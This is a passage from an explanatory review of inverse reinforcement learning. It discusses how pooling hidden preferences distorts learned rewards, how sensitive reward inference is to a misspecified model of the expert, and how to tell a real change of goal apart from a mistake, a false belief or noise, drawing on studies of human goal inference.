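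Still, the number of reward functions cannot explain all the differences in the table. The two entropy methods also had one reward function each and did badly on both intentions. Comparing PRISM with either of them alone would have made the case for several rewards look much stronger than it is.

### What pooling does to preferences

There is more developed theory about a related problem, learning from people's choices between pairs of options. Developers of chatbots use such choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People say which of two replies they prefer, a reward model learns to score replies accordingly, and the developers train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. The usual model of a choice is the softmax rule with two options:

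P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

where u is the score that the method must learn.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study choices that depend on "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not given to the reward model. Examples include who is answering, which instructions they received and what day it is. An expert's current subgoal is likewise hidden context for an observer who records only states.

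They prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, the learned scores rank the options by their Borda count, a measure borrowed from voting theory. For n options,

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ P(a preferred to b), with the sum running over all options b

The Borda count is the average share of comparisons that an option wins, where an option counts as preferred to itself half the time. It does not reflect how strong anyone's preferences are.

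For example, suppose a person wants different drinks on working days than on days off, and 60% of the days in the data are working days. The numbers are how much they would enjoy each drink.

| Drink | Working days | Days off | Average enjoyment | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Tea | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.63 |
| Water | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

Coffee has by far the highest average and wins 60% of comparisons against each of tea and water. But tea beats water every time, which lifts its Borda count above coffee's. A method that doesn't account for the day will therefore rank tea as this person's favourite. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist in general, so a method can fail to rank the best option first even when most comparisons favour it over each alternative.

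An assistant that always served tea would give an average enjoyment of 1.4, while one that always served coffee would give 6.0. An assistant that learned two sets of preferences and knew which day it was would reach 6.8. In this example, most of the loss from always serving tea comes from combining the preferences badly, and only 0.8 comes from having to serve the same drink every day.

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the person's enjoyment of coffee on working days were 1.1 instead of 10. Coffee would still narrowly beat tea on those days, so every comparison would come out as before, but coffee's average enjoyment would fall to 0.66 and tea would be the better choice. Since the data are identical in both cases, no method that learns only from comparisons can be right in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

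They also describe when pooling is harmless. The learned ranking matches the ranking by average enjoyment if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently, and that variation meets some mild technical conditions. A person whose judgement of each drink varied randomly by the same small amount would meet this condition. The person in the table does not, because the day changes their enjoyment of coffee by 10 points and of water by only 1.

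These theorems concern comparisons, but demonstrations can contain more information. The steps of a walk are ordered, so an observer may be able to tell from the earlier steps which goal applies, whereas two isolated answers about drinks provide no such information. But a single-reward method that treats each recorded action separately discards the order, which leaves it with much the same problem as having only isolated answers.

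### One reward model trained on two objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on language models. They used a public dataset of paired chatbot replies. People had picked the more helpful reply in half the pairs and the less harmful reply in the other half. They trained one reward model on each half and a third on both halves.

They then gave each reward model pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts (requests designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful). They also measured how often each model agreed with people about which of two replies to a harmless request was more helpful.

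| Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model, a compromise between the others, judges helpfulness nearly as well as the specialist but ranks the harmful reply higher a quarter of the time. Its scores also misrepresent the people who supplied the data, because they fit a rater who always accepts some harm in exchange for some help, while the actual raters were asked to judge one criterion at a time.

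Training two reward models would describe the data better, but it would not settle what a chatbot should do when their scores conflict. Somebody would still have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, but they could do so openly instead of leaving it to the mixture of data.

The researchers' own proposal keeps one model but has it predict a range of scores for each reply. This lets them calculate r², the share of the variation in scores that the replies themselves explain:

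r² = variance of average scores / (variance of average scores + average variance within a reply's range)

In one version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. In another version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop correctly indicates that the pooled data are missing something, but the user cannot tell from r² what that is, because inconsistent raters would also lower it.

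Using the range can also make the model more cautious. Judging each reply by a score near the bottom of its range, instead of by its average score, reduced how often the second version preferred the harmful reply from 32.1% to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. So a single model can avoid some of the damage from averaging if it represents the disagreement, even without labels for the two objectives.

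### Small errors in the model of the expert

An observer's model of the expert can be wrong because it pools several goals, but also in other ways. Skalse and Abate ask more generally how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable. In their setup, the expert turns its true reward function into a policy by one rule, while the observer assumes another. The observer then finds the reward function that would have produced the same policy under the assumed rule.

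A 2022 paper proves that when the expert is assumed to be perfectly optimal, no departure from this assumption is guaranteed to be harmless. Assuming that the expert follows a softmax rule tolerates more error. If the expert takes every action with some probability but takes the best ones most often, the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one, regardless of how often the expert takes each of the other actions.

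This may help to explain IAVI's results in the frustration experiment. If we consider only the "goal" intention, an expert that mostly heads for the goal takes the best action most often, and its retreats are noise. A method based on the softmax rule can then find the right policy for that intention. But the theorem assumes that the expert has one true reward function and a stationary policy, so it applies to an expert with two intentions only by analogy, and it doesn't guarantee anything about the less common one.

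The guarantees are narrower if the observer wants to rank all policies correctly, not just find the best one. Under the softmax rule, a wrong β is then the only error guaranteed to be harmless. Even for finding the best policy, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can be harmful. In 2022, Skalse and Abate thought the inferred reward would presumably be nearly right if these quantities were, but they left the question open.

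Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies in the same order. They prove that the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 when there is an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small. They describe rewards at that distance as nearly unrelated. For the softmax rule, even a small change in the observed policy can correspond to a distance arbitrarily close to 1.

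Suppose the corridor recording contains ten full laps and then one more crossing from left to right. In each middle cell, the agent has gone right 11 times and left 10 times. The best-fitting reward function slightly favours the right end, so a robot that maximised it would head right and stay as close to that end as it could. If the extra crossing had been from right to left, the robot would have gone to the left end instead. Fitting a single reward function therefore produces opposite goals from two recordings of almost the same behaviour.

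These theorems describe what an observer can't rule out, not what usually happens. They allow for every possible reward function, including implausible ones, and Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the candidates could avoid some of the problems. This is a possible argument for single-goal rewards. In their earlier paper, they say that if only one transition has a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal, so assuming the wrong discount factor would do no harm.

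Simple rewards make inference less sensitive to errors in the discount factor, but do not remove the sensitivity. When moves are reliable, the quickest route to a positive reward is best at any discount factor, but when outcomes are uncertain, the best route can depend on it. Suppose an agent can take a gamble that reaches the goal in one step half the time and otherwise never, or a safe route that takes ten steps. At γ = 0.9 the gamble is worth 0.45 and the safe route 0.35, but at γ = 0.99 they are worth about 0.50 and 0.90. An observer who assumes the wrong discount factor could therefore mistake a sensible choice of route for a lack of interest in the goal.

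### When one reward is safe

A single reward function is a reasonable choice when the expert wants the same thing throughout, or when the state includes whatever changes what it wants. The observer can partly check this by grouping the visits to each state by the expert's previous position. If one reward function on the recorded states explains the behaviour, the previous position should not affect the next action. In the corridor, the previous position determines the next action, since the agent always goes right after entering a cell from the left.

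Behaviour that passes this check may still depend on a longer memory, such as a mouse's memory of its last drink. If it fails, the recorded state is missing something, though the cause could be a habit of moving in one direction rather than a goal.

A reward function that misrepresents the demonstrator's intentions may still be good enough for imitation if the learned policy does well on new demonstrations and the learner will work in the same environment. The task must also be one that the reward function can express.

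One reward may also be enough when a single aim dominates and the others don't matter to the user. A company that wants a robot to reach the goal in the frustration grid may not care how the demonstrator behaved after giving up. But the same reward would work poorly for helping the demonstrator, who sometimes did want to go back.

If the data come from many people or occasions, averaging is safe when the hidden differences affect all options in much the same way. It is risky when a minority cares a great deal about one option. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, so training it with a pooled reward model makes it mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but the students who need the grant may never hear of it.

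Using the inferred reward in a new environment requires the most confidence, because the learner then relies on the reasons for the behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. The observer should at least test whether the conclusions hold under small changes to the discount factor and the transition probabilities. A nearly flat reward implies that the expert is indifferent, and a very low β implies that it is incompetent, so both are suspect if the expert moves efficiently, for example by repeatedly crossing a corridor in four steps when a random agent would need 16.

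## Telling a change of goal from a mistake, a false belief or noise

A method that looks for several goals can explain the agent in the corridor, but it can also invent a goal for an expert who has only made a mistake. Suppose a woman is walking from her office to the station. At a junction she leaves the main road, goes a few blocks up a side street, turns round, comes back to the junction and continues to the station. An observer who has recorded only her position could explain this detour in at least five ways:

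- Temporary subgoal: she wanted to post a letter, and there is a postbox up the side street.
- Random error: she wasn't paying attention and took the wrong turning.
- Short-sighted plan: the side street points towards the station, and she didn't think far enough ahead to remember that it ends at the railway line.
- False belief: she thought that a footbridge at the end of the side street was open, but it closed last week.
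- Unseen circumstance: the police had closed the main road and were sending people up the side street, but they reopened it while she was there.

Her goal changed only if she went to post a letter. In the other four cases she wanted to reach the station throughout. A subgoal method could still describe all five the same way, with a subgoal at the point where she turned round.

The table shows what each explanation predicts if the evening were repeated, either exactly or with one change. The last column covers other people walking to the station that evening.

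| Explanation | Detour if nothing changes? | If she has time to plan? | If she sees an up-to-date street map? | Do other people take the detour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting a letter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random error | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Short-sighted plan | Quite likely | No | No | A few might |
| False belief | Yes | Yes | No | Only if they think the bridge is open |
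| Closed road | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Any two explanations differ in at least one column. For example, time to plan would prevent the short-sighted detour but not the one caused by a false belief, because careful planning with wrong information still leads to the bridge.

Watching her the next day doesn't recreate the conditions of that evening. By then she has posted the letter or found out that the bridge is closed, so if she walks straight to the station, all five explanations remain possible. The observer would learn more by watching many people in the same position, waiting until she has another letter, or asking her.

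### How people explain a detour

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, studied how people explain other people's detours. Participants watched a small circle move through a simple maze, leaving a trail. The researchers told them that the circle was an intelligent alien. In the first two experiments, the maze was 17 squares wide and 9 high, and the letters A, B and C marked the possible goals. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it had a gap that the alien could pass through.

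Baker and colleagues compared people's answers with four models. In all four, each step has a cost, and the alien knows the maze and follows the softmax choice rule.

- Fixed goal: the alien heads for one place until it arrives. The model can explain a detour only as noise.
- Changing goal: after each action, there is some probability that the alien's goal changes.
- Goal with subgoals: the alien has one final goal but may visit another place on the way.
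- Last move only: the goal can change freely after every action, so only the alien's latest move is evidence of its current goal.

The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements. These figures come from cross-validation, which tests a model on data not used to fit its parameters, so an extra parameter brings no automatic advantage.

| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: future route |
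|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with subgoals | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, 16 people saw 99 animations that stopped partway, and rated how likely each letter was to be the alien's goal. The changing-goal model matched their ratings best. In one animation, the alien went round the wall although there was a gap in it. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. When the alien turned towards B, they quickly switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely. The last-move model followed the switch, but it had not matched people's earlier preference for A, because the latest move then fitted both letters equally well. Cases like this were fairly rare, so the difference between the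 changing-goal model (0.97) and the last-move model (0.96) is small, although statistically significant.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw each path up to its last stopping point and then rated which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier moment. The changing-goal model did best again. But the fixed-goal and subgoal models made the same prediction for every moment on a path, so they were bound to do badly once people's ratings varied between moments. Asking about a particular moment may also have encouraged people to think that the goal had changed, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

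The model's best-fitting probability of a change was 0.25 per action in the first experiment and 0.65 in the second. Taken literally, these figures mean that a goal lasts four actions on average in the first experiment and fewer than two in the second. People probably didn't think the aliens changed goals that often. The parameter also controls how quickly the model discounts older evidence, which probably better describes what people were doing.

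The third experiment tested whether people would expect the alien to make the same detour again. The 23 participants saw between one and four of an alien's paths to a single marked goal. They then judged whether, from a new starting point, it would take a direct route or one that passed through a suspected subgoal. People expected the indirect route if the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same square. They did not expect it if the alien had turned only to get round a wall, or if its direct paths had no square in common.

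The subgoal model predicted these judgements very well. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each earlier detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so it predicted more arbitrary changes instead of another visit to the same place.

A calculation for the woman's walk shows why long and repeated detours favour a subgoal over random error. Suppose there is a 5% chance that she has an errand, which could be at any of 100 places. At each step she goes the right way with probability 0.9 and makes the particular wrong move in the recording with probability 0.1. We only need to compare the steps away from the main road, because the steps back are equally likely under both explanations.

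| Detour | Probability as errors | Probability as an errand | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, once | 0.95 × 0.1³ = 0.00095 | 0.0005 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.00036 | Errors, by 2.6 to 1 |
| 4 steps, once | 0.95 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000095 | 0.0005 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.00033 | Errand, by 3.5 to 1 |
| 3 steps to the same place, on two days | 0.95 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.000001 | 0.0005 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.00027 | Errand, by 280 to 1 |

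The last row assumes that she has the same errand on both days or on neither. The table also compares errands only with random errors. A false belief about the footbridge would also produce a long detour, and everyone who shared that belief would walk to the same place. The length and repetition of a detour are therefore good evidence against noise but much weaker evidence for a subgoal.

Baker and colleagues' results describe how observers attribute goals, which can differ from the goals agents have. When the alien went round the wall and then turned towards B, the changing-goal model explained the path as a probable switch from another goal to B. But the researchers had produced the path by choosing B as the destination and then choosing the longer way round, so there was no change of goal in the design. The alien could also have wanted B all along without noticing the gap, but none of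 the four models allows for that. Participants rated only goals, so they could have answered "B" whether they thought the alien had missed the gap or changed its mind.

### Detours with the same goal throughout

Other researchers have modelled agents that make detours while keeping the same goal. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assume that an agent plans only part of the way to its goal. The agent examines a limited number of states, chooses a promising one, carries out the plan to reach it and then plans again. The limit varies at random and, with the settings in their accuracy tests, averages about 38 states, in puzzles that can have around 100,000.

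In one puzzle, the agent has to fetch one of three gems from a maze. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that plans only a short way ahead may set off towards a gem, realise that it needs another key and go back. It may also use its only key on the first of two doors and get stuck at the second. A subgoal method might explain the backtracking with an extra goal, but in this model the agent wants the same gem from start to finish.

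To infer the goal, the observer keeps many guesses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. After each new move, it drops the guesses that fit badly and extends the others. In a pilot study, eight people judged ten paths, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with this method's inferences and 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL, which used the softmax rule.

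Eight people is a very small sample, and their judgements again show only how observers think. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues got better evidence about agents by recording five people solving puzzles with known goals, 30 paths each. Three-quarters of the way through a path, the method ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle, where guessing would have given 33%, and 73% of the time in a puzzle about stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, where guessing would have given 20%. So limited planning is a useful model of real people too, at least in puzzles where the observer has a short list of possible goals.

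Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, added two more kinds of mistake. The agent may carry out the wrong action by accident, or it may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear". They point out that the length of a detour can help distinguish an accidental action from a bad plan. Someone who goes back for their keys after one step out of the house may have walked out by accident, but someone who gets as far as the bus stop before turning round probably failed to plan ahead.

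The model's inferences correlated with the judgements of 18 people in the gem puzzle (0.87) and 27 in the block puzzle (0.86). In one path, the agent used a key on the first of two doors that led to the red gem, which put the gem permanently out of reach. At that moment, both people and the model inferred that the agent wanted the red gem. The softmax model shifted towards the yellow gem because that was the only one the agent could still get without a key. It wrongly treated the failure as evidence that the agent had never wanted the red gem.

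The full model was not the best for every kind of mistake. Models with only random action errors did slightly better on accidental moves in the gem puzzle. The softmax model also did well on bad plans in the block puzzle, probably because the agent corrected them within one or two moves, which made them look like slips. People were poor at saying what had gone wrong. They noticed 70% of the block-stacking mistakes they watched but correctly identified accidental actions only 20% of the time. They could therefore infer the goal fairly well without knowing what kind of mistake the agent had made.

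Neither of these comparisons with human judgement included a model in which the agent really changes its mind, and Baker and colleagues did not include limited planning. The high correlations therefore don't show whether people would explain a detour as a change of goal or a planning mistake when it fits both. The difference between the two can also be small. An agent that spells "paer" and then corrects it has pursued two goals in turn. It counts as mistaken only because the model also contains an intended word that never changes.

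### Why more goals make the ambiguity worse

Dividing behaviour into too many segments often looks like success, because adding intentions to a model tends to improve its fit. Baker and colleagues note that enough subgoals can make even random deviations look deliberate.

The problem is most severe when the reward function can change at every step. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* uses a result from Cao and colleagues that describes all the reward functions compatible with a policy. For a maximum entropy expert, which follows a version of the softmax rule, they are

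r_t(s, a) = ln π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

where π_t is the expert's policy at time t and ν_t(s) is the value of being in state s at that time. Apart from the values after the final step, which are zero, the observer can choose every ν freely. Whatever the choice, the resulting rewards make the observed policy optimal.

Suppose the woman at the junction takes the side street with probability 0.9 and the main road with probability 0.1. If every ν is zero, the rewards are ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11 for the side street and ln 0.1 ≈ −2.30 for the main road, so she seems to like turning off. Now suppose that being in the side street a moment later is worth 5 and that γ = 1. The reward for turning off becomes −5.11 and the reward for the main road stays at −2.30, so she dislikes turning off but puts up with it for something better later. Both versions give the same probabilities, so we can't tell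 them apart by recording more of the same behaviour.

On a 25-square grid with five actions and 50 time steps, a changing reward function has 6,250 values, and the observer can choose 1,250 of the ν values freely. If the reward function and policy never change and there is no final step, the same formula leaves only 25 free numbers, one per square.

The formula works for any policy that gives every action some probability, even one full of mistakes. An observer using it could always conclude that the woman wanted to take each wrong turning when she took it. A model with that much freedom cannot identify a mistake, because it can explain every action by a preference.

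### Separating preferences from errors

Requiring the reward function to stay fixed does not remove this problem if the observer also has to work out how the expert makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R). R is its reward function, and p is its planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy:

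p(R) = π

The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors. Even an observer who knows the policy π exactly cannot infer a unique pair from it. For example, all four pairs below produce the same walk.

| What the woman wants | How she turns wants into actions |
|---|---|
| To reach the station | She plans well, with occasional mistakes |
| To avoid the station | She does exactly what someone who wanted to reach it would do |
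| To take each action that she in fact takes | She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | She takes these actions whatever she wants |

Any reward function can appear in such a pair, because the planner's output need not depend on it. Observing the woman in other places would not help either. If she walks straight to a café, she may want to reach it, or she may want to avoid it and be equally bad at doing so.

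Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations would not rule out the last three rows, although most people would reject them as absurd. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every pair of planner and reward determines the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. A very short program can turn the policy into either of the last two explanations, so those are about as simple as an explanation can be. The second row is about as complex as the first, because it only reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner.

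They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably more complex than these, because it must specify exactly how and when the agent is biased. They support this conjecture with evidence that people's ideas of what is rational differ between cultures and can change when someone rephrases or reorders the questions.

One could reply that the shortest program for the woman's policy may work by calculating a route to the station. Her real goal would then be somewhere inside the program, even if the program output an absurd pair. But the observer would still have to decide which part of the program represents her goal and which part represents her mistakes. One could also reply that small differences in length matter, because under a simplicity prior each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about 1,000 times less likely. But a different programming language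 could favour the opposite explanation.

People constantly infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation alone, such as the assumption that people usually choose reasonably well. The agreement between participants and models in the maze experiments fits this view, but shared assumptions can still be wrong.

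IRL methods make such assumptions too. The softmax rule with a positive β excludes an expert who systematically does the opposite of what she wants, and single-goal rewards exclude a separate reward for every action. The theorem is therefore no reason to abandon IRL. But these assumptions are not enough to tell whether a letter or a closed footbridge explains the behaviour, which is the kind of question that matters in practice.

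An observer could also use tasks with known goals to learn how people make mistakes. For example, researchers could ask 100 people to walk to the station and count how many go up the side street. If 30 did, the same detour by someone with an unknown goal would be weak evidence of an errand. This approach still assumes that people accept the goals researchers give them and make similar mistakes when they choose their own, but researchers can at least partly test those assumptions.

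### Limiting how the reward can change

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* limits how rewards can change over time by adding one of two restrictions. The first selects the explanation with the fewest switches between reward functions. Working backwards from the end of the demonstration, the algorithm finds the longest final stretch that a single constant reward function can explain. It places a switch at the start of that stretch, then repeats the search on what remains. This works because a reward function that explains a stretch also explains every part of it, so making a stretch as long as possible never adds a switch elsewhere.

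The paper proves that this procedure finds the fewest possible switches in reasonable computing time if the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. One step of the published proof is supposed to keep the reward constant over a stretch of time, but it changes the reward at a single moment. The conclusion still holds, because making a matching adjustment at every moment in the stretch keeps the reward constant and leaves the policy unchanged.

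The smallest possible number of switches may not be the true number. If the expert switches often and the observer knows the expert's policy exactly, the method should still find most of the switches. On the 25-square grid, explaining two consecutive steps with one reward function means satisfying 250 equations with 175 unknowns, which will rarely be possible if the two true rewards are unrelated.

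Real observers have to estimate the policy from demonstrations, so the method accepts any reward function that fits within a margin of error. In the main test, the reward changed five times in 50 steps. The table shows averages over ten sets of rewards. In the last column, a score of 1 means the method divided the time steps correctly, and 0 is the score expected by chance.

| Demonstrations | Switches found | Agreement with the true division |
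|---|---|---|
| Exact policy known | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.88 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |

With less data, the margin of error is wider and the method merges stretches that had different rewards. If the agent's visits were spread evenly over the grid, 200,000 demonstrations would give a margin of about 0.025 for each action probability, compared with 0.004 for eight million. The method therefore errs towards too few segments, which the paper presents as an advantage because the explanation stays simple when the data are uncertain. However, if an expert switches goals often, the method will miss some of them. The test had too few switches to show how badly the method would do in that case, and it needed far more demonstrations than most studies of people or animals could collect.

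The second restriction allows the reward to change at every step but requires it to be a weighted mixture of a few shared features. Dynamic IRL mixes its goal maps in a similar way but also assumes that the weights drift gradually. The method puts the rewards for each time step in a column of a table and looks for the table that needs the fewest features. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so the method instead minimises the sum of the table's singular values, a standard substitute that does not always give the fewest features.

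In a test with two features, "home" and "water", the method recovered both places. Its rewards also transferred well to a grid with new barriers. The resulting policy gave the expert's actions an average log-probability of −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true rewards and −1.355 for dynamic IRL. The comparison with dynamic IRL was uneven, because it could not handle as many demonstrations and received far fewer.

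Shared features suit an expert that often switches between the same few goals, since returning to an old goal doesn't make the explanation more complex. They help much less if the expert keeps finding new goals, because each one may need another feature.

Both restrictions also make the reward depend on the time. Suppose the woman has a letter to post on one evening in five. Pooling all her walks gives a policy that takes the side street 20% of the time. The inferred reward at that moment is the same every evening, so it describes a slight taste for the side street rather than an errand she has only on some evenings.

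Neither restriction allows the method to detect a false belief, because the method assumes that the expert knows how the world works. Suppose every commuter walks towards the closed footbridge, sees a closure sign at the twentieth step and turns back. Because the policy changes sharply at that step, the method would probably infer that the commuters' goal changed from the bridge to the station. Recording more commuters would make the observer more confident in this mistaken explanation.
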